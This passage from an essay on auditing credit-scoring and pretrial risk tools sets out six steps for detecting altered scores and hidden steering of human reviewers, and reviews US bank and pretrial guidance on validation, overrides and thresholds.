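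But this works only for people who object. If the model wrongly lowers the scores of 100 applicants and 90 of them accept the refusal, the officer will never see those 90 mistakes. People who don't understand the explanation, or who have no time to argue over a small loan, won't be among the 30. Green's case for institutional oversight is strongest here, because an error that affects many people in the same way is easier to find by testing the model than by waiting for complaints.

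Individual reviewers can handle disputed cases while the institution is responsible for whether the system works. The law should not accept the presence of a reviewer as proof that someone has checked the algorithm.

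## Auditing the pipeline for hidden steering

Auditing the algorithm includes checking how well it predicts and how its output affects the people who use it. The six steps below cover both. Numbers without a source are illustrative.

### Step 1: Record what the human saw

For every case, the lender or court should record the model's estimate, what the screen displayed, the threshold in force that day, the human's decision and the reason for any override. Courts should record more than "release" or "detain", because judges may agree to release someone but add conditions, as Multnomah County, Oregon, notes in its report on validating the PSA.

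*Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sorted overrides by reason. Some follow a special bank policy, some rest on information the model lacks, and some come from "gut feeling". If a lender records these separately, it can check whether each kind turns out well.

The bulletin also measured overrides separately on each side of the threshold. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the threshold whom the lender refuses, and the low-side rate is the share below it whom the lender approves. Lender A, from the discussion of EU law, has an overall override rate of 21%, but a high-side rate of 30% and a low-side rate of 1%.

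Some banks sent applications in a middle band of scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left those cases out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using 210 as the cut-off when counting overrides. Otherwise, a lender could lower its reported override rate by widening the band.

An accurate log exposes an altered score immediately, because one column has 80% and the next has 94%. To check that the log is accurate, an auditor can rerun the stored model on a random sample of cases, using the original inputs and the exact version of the model. The 2011 US guidance on model risk, in the version posted by the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures bank deposits, similarly said that only approved people should be able to change the code and that the bank should log every change.

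Xu and Dean raise the possibility that developers could train a model to influence decisions rather than predict outcomes. Rerunning such a model wouldn't reveal the steering, because its "own estimate" would also be 94%.

### Step 2: Compare the scores with what happened

If applicants with a displayed repayment probability of 94% repay only 80% of the time, the displayed score is wrong. If the log records the model's estimate as 80%, someone altered the displayed score. If the log also records 94%, the model may be out of date, a recession may have begun, or someone may have built the model to mislead, and an auditor can't tell which from repayment outcomes alone.

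A gap this large shows up in a small sample. Among 100 borrowers with an accurate score of 94%, chance would rarely push the repayment rate below 89%. But it would take about 1,500 loans to distinguish a displayed 82% from a true 80%. The OCC also warned that a borrower's quality may not become clear for 18 to 24 months, so the results arrive late.

Some common tests would miss the alteration. According to the 1997 bulletin, developers often call a model valid if it still ranks people correctly by risk. In the bulletin's example, a score of 200 used to mean 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30, but the model passes because higher scores still mean lower risk. Xu and Dean's altered scores would also pass because they leave everyone in the same order. The auditor therefore has to test calibration as well as ranking.

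#### Alterations that cancel out

Suppose a lender shows a score of 80% for 1,000 applicants and approves them all. The model's estimate was 90% for the 500 in group A and 70% for the 500 in group B.

| | Score shown | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Group B | 80% | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Everyone | 80% | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Opposite alterations to the scores, like those in Xu and Dean's bail example, can cancel out and leave the overall figure looking perfect. A lender could also raise the scores it shows to a cautious officer and lower those it shows to a lenient one. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison for each officer.

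Splitting the data makes each result less certain. With 20 officers and two groups, 1,000 loans leave 25 in each combination, so the margin of error on an 80% repayment rate is about 16 percentage points. Comparing the displayed scores with the model's estimates avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who repaid.

#### Missing outcomes

Selective labels limit this step further. If the lender lowers someone's score from 80% to 60% and the officer refuses the loan, there is no repayment outcome to compare with either number. The same is true if a judge detains a defendant because of a lowered score. Outcomes are therefore much more useful for detecting alterations that helped people than alterations that hurt them. To detect alterations that hurt people, the auditor has to rely on the log.

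### Step 3: Look for a jump at the threshold

Suppose a lender recommends approval for applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is 80% or higher. Applicants at 79% and 81% are almost equally risky, but officers approve 30% of those at 79% and 75% of those at 81%. The recommendation is probably influencing the officers' decisions. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point difference is about 33 to 57 points.

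The recommendation may not be the only thing that changes at the threshold, however. In Kentucky, judges were already more lenient just below the line between moderate and high risk before the law attached a recommendation to it. A loan officer who sees the exact score and agrees with the 80% standard would also produce a jump there, even without the recommendation. Moving the threshold can help identify the cause. If the lender moves it to 78% and the jump soon follows, the recommendation is the likely cause.

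Staff might also adjust an applicant's details to raise the score above the threshold. The OCC warned about lenders that help only some applicants improve their qualifications before scoring. One sign would be an unusually large number of applicants just above the threshold, such as 210 at 81% but only 120 at 79%. Applicants just above and just below the threshold might then differ in ways that the score doesn't show, and the jump would no longer measure the recommendation's effect.

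Even a clean result applies only to people near the threshold, so we can't use it to infer how officers would have treated someone at 55% or 98% without the recommendation.

### Step 4: Withhold the recommendation at random

A lender can hide the recommendation in a random 10% of cases. Suppose officers approve 58% of 1,000 applications without it and 62% of 9,000 with it. The recommendation raised approvals by four percentage points, with a margin of error of

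$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{1000} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{9000}} \approx 0.032.$$

The 95% range is therefore roughly 1 to 7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Splitting the 10,000 cases evenly would narrow the range to about 2 to 6 points, but half of all applicants would go through the process without the recommendation.

The auditor has to decide exactly what to hide. As Imai and colleagues describe, the printout in the Dane County trial contained the scores and the criminal history behind them as well as the recommendation, so a court that wanted to isolate the recommendation's effect would have to show the scores in both groups.

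Officers who have worked with a tool for years may also remember its threshold and apply it when the recommendation is missing. The four points would then understate the tool's influence. And if the recommendation raises approvals for one group and lowers them for another, the average effect could be close to zero.

#### Costs and objections in court

A randomized trial in a court takes a long time. Dane County planned about 30 months of random assignment, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and then two years of follow-up. Distinguishing a difference as small as two points from chance would take about 9,200 cases, split evenly between the two groups. At the rate of first arrests in the trial's first year, collecting that many would take nearly five years.

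The main ethical objection is that people in the comparison group may go to jail. In Utah, where the PSA seems to have reduced needless bail, defendants whose judges didn't have it could reasonably complain that a random draw kept them in jail. It is also hard for someone in custody to consent freely. There may be a legal obstacle too, since a court can't simply hide a risk band that the law requires judges to consider, as Kentucky's does.

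The best defence of withholding the tool from some defendants is that nobody knows beforehand whether it helps. In Dane County, defendants without the PSA still got an ordinary hearing, at which the judge had a sworn police statement. Harvard's review board approved the experiment. Imai and colleagues also cite experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia that tested how bail guidelines affected judges decades earlier.

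This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. A court that already has good evidence that a recommendation prevents needless detention should not keep hiding it just to measure the effect more precisely. Until then, hiding the recommendation but not the scores seems easier to justify than hiding both, because the judge loses less information. A county introducing a tool gradually could also choose at random which judges receive it first.

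### Step 5: Ask for a view before the output appears

To find out which decisions the recommendation changed, the lender can ask some officers to enter a provisional decision before seeing the output and a final one afterward. Random withholding doesn't identify those decisions. Here is a possible result for 1,000 applications.

| Recommendation | Officer first disagreed | Then switched to follow it |
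|---|---|---|
| Approve (600 cases) | 90 | 60 |
| Refuse (400 cases) | 70 | 40 |

If nobody switched the other way, approvals rose by only 20, or two percentage points. But the recommendation changed 100 decisions, or 10% of the total. An auditor who had only the average from step 4 might have concluded that the recommendation hardly mattered.

Asking officers to record an opinion before they see the recommendation can change what they do. An officer who normally looks at the recommendation first now has to read the file and form an opinion. Having written it down, they may stick to it to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make the recommendation seem less influential than it is in ordinary work. An officer in a hurry might instead enter anything, knowing they can change it later, and the recommendation would then seem more influential than it is.

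The lender can measure how recording a view before seeing the model's output affects approvals by choosing at random which officers must do it. If officers approve 62% of applications in ordinary work and 60% when they have to record a view first, the requirement has lowered approvals by two percentage points. Lenders that employ officers to catch the model's mistakes may want to keep the requirement permanently, because an opinion formed before seeing the output is probably more useful for that purpose than one formed afterwards.

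### Step 6: Treat a new threshold as a new policy

Steps 1 and 2 can expose an altered score because it is false, but they can't check a threshold in the same way, because a threshold is a choice and the data contain no correct value for it. This matters most when the human sees only a yes-or-no output, as in the earlier example where the lender wanted to approve everyone above 40% and the officer's own standard was 60%.

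| | Altered score | Threshold that suits the lender |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | "94%" | "Approve" |
| What the model found | 80% | A score above the 40% threshold |
| Is the display false? | Yes | No |
| Share who repay | 80%, not 94% | 70%, as expected |
| Result of the outcome check | Fails | Passes |

The officer still follows "approve" because it meets the obedience condition. Steps 3 to 5 would show that the recommendation changes decisions, but they would show the same for a recommendation that serves the officer's aims. To find out whose aims it serves, someone has to ask who chose 40% and why.

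The lender's accounts can provide part of the answer. A threshold of 40% makes financial sense if a default costs two thirds of what a good loan earns. If the accounts show that a default costs one and a half times what a good loan earns, the matching threshold is 60%. The auditor can then look for an explanation for the difference, such as a fee the lender earns on every loan.

Each threshold change should therefore have a named owner and a published record of the reason, the old and new values, the date and the expected effect. For instance, a court that lowered its detention threshold from 20% to 10% would have to state how many more people it expected to detain and how many of them would have complied if released. An official could still give an insincere reason, but people outside the office could dispute it.

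Banks have often treated thresholds as a routine management tool. The OCC's 1997 bulletin describes moving the cut-off as the "easiest adjustment" for a bank that wants to keep losses at a level consistent with its profit goals. That is a legitimate aim, but the loan officer sees the same word, "approve", before and after the change. The OCC also recommended that banks keep a chronological log of events that affect lending, including changes in strategy, and noted that many didn't.

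A lender may worry that competitors will copy a published threshold or that applicants will manipulate their details to reach it. It could give the number to its officers and regulator and publish only the reason for it. A public court has much less justification for keeping its threshold secret.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Lenders can have the same override rate even when recommendations influence their officers by very different amounts. For example, officers at two lenders each override 3% of recommendations. When auditors ask for officers' views before showing them the recommendation, officers at the first lender agree with it in 96% of cases. Officers at the second agree in only 70%, and in most of the other cases they change their minds after seeing it.

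Neither figure shows whether the advice is good, because officers may follow bad advice to avoid effort or blame. A low override rate doesn't prove that oversight is absent either, since an officer who reads every file carefully and finds few mistakes will also rarely override. A lender could test its oversight by planting a few practice files with obvious errors, such as an income with an extra zero, and counting how many the officers catch.

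Regulators have worried more about override rates that are too high than too low. The OCC wanted banks to set a maximum rate, because too many overrides would defeat the purpose of using a model, but it did not ask for a minimum. The FDIC treats a high rate as a common sign that the model needs revision. More usefully, it tells banks to track how overrides turn out, and treats overrides that consistently improve on the model as another warning sign.

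Under the old rules in the 1997 bulletin, examiners could also use overrides to look for discrimination. They could compare applicants a bank had approved through an override with applicants from a legally protected group whom it had refused despite similar scores. A lender could have a very low override rate and still fail this test if its few overrides all favoured one group.

### What the guidance for banks asks for

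Much of this detail disappeared from US bank guidance in 2026. On April 17, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring bulletin that day.

The new guidance covers step 2 best. It describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model as customers and markets change, including when a bank buys the model from another company. It also supports parts of steps 1 and 6, since it recommends documentation, an inventory of models and clear responsibility for each stage of a model's life. But it doesn't mention overrides or approval thresholds, and it doesn't call for the tests in steps 3 to 5.

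A threshold could fall outside the definition of a model in the Federal Reserve's guidance, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. "Approve if the score is at least 80%" looks like such a rule, although the score itself would normally be covered. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a threshold that steers officers towards more profitable loans isn't an obvious risk in that sense. But the Federal Reserve warns that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and this warning is probably the best basis in the text for examining thresholds.

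None of this guidance is binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. Regulation B still requires lenders that use statistical credit scoring to review periodically how well it performs.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but is meant mainly for generative AI and agents. Other models, such as conventional credit scores, remain under the April guidance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the framework distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene. The framework doesn't set enforceable standards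 either.

### What the guidance for pretrial tools asks for

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells jurisdictions to validate the PSA before they use it, or after a year of use if they can't do it sooner, and to repeat this every few years. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* defines validation as testing whether the estimated risk matches what people do. This is step 2, and it doesn't measure how the tool affects judges.

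Some places require validation by law. California's SB 36 required pretrial agencies that use a risk tool to validate it by July 2021 and regularly after that, according to Sacramento County Probation's *Sacramento PSA Validation* (2022). That was the county's second validation. The pandemic had changed who was arrested and slowed the courts, so the people in its data were probably unlike those judges would see in normal times.

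According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), jurisdictions that use the PSA must have a quality-assurance policy to make sure staff calculate scores accurately, and they must train the people who use the scores. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* calls for a local policy team to oversee the tool after its introduction. That team would be a natural choice to manage changes to the local matrix.

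A change to a county's matrix could send many more defendants to stricter conditions while the county still passed every validation, because the scores would predict outcomes just as well as before. The county already has to collect scores and outcomes to validate the PSA. If it also kept the matrix version, the recommendation and the judge's full decision for each case, it could look for jumps in judges' decisions at the thresholds without running an experiment or withholding anything from a judge.
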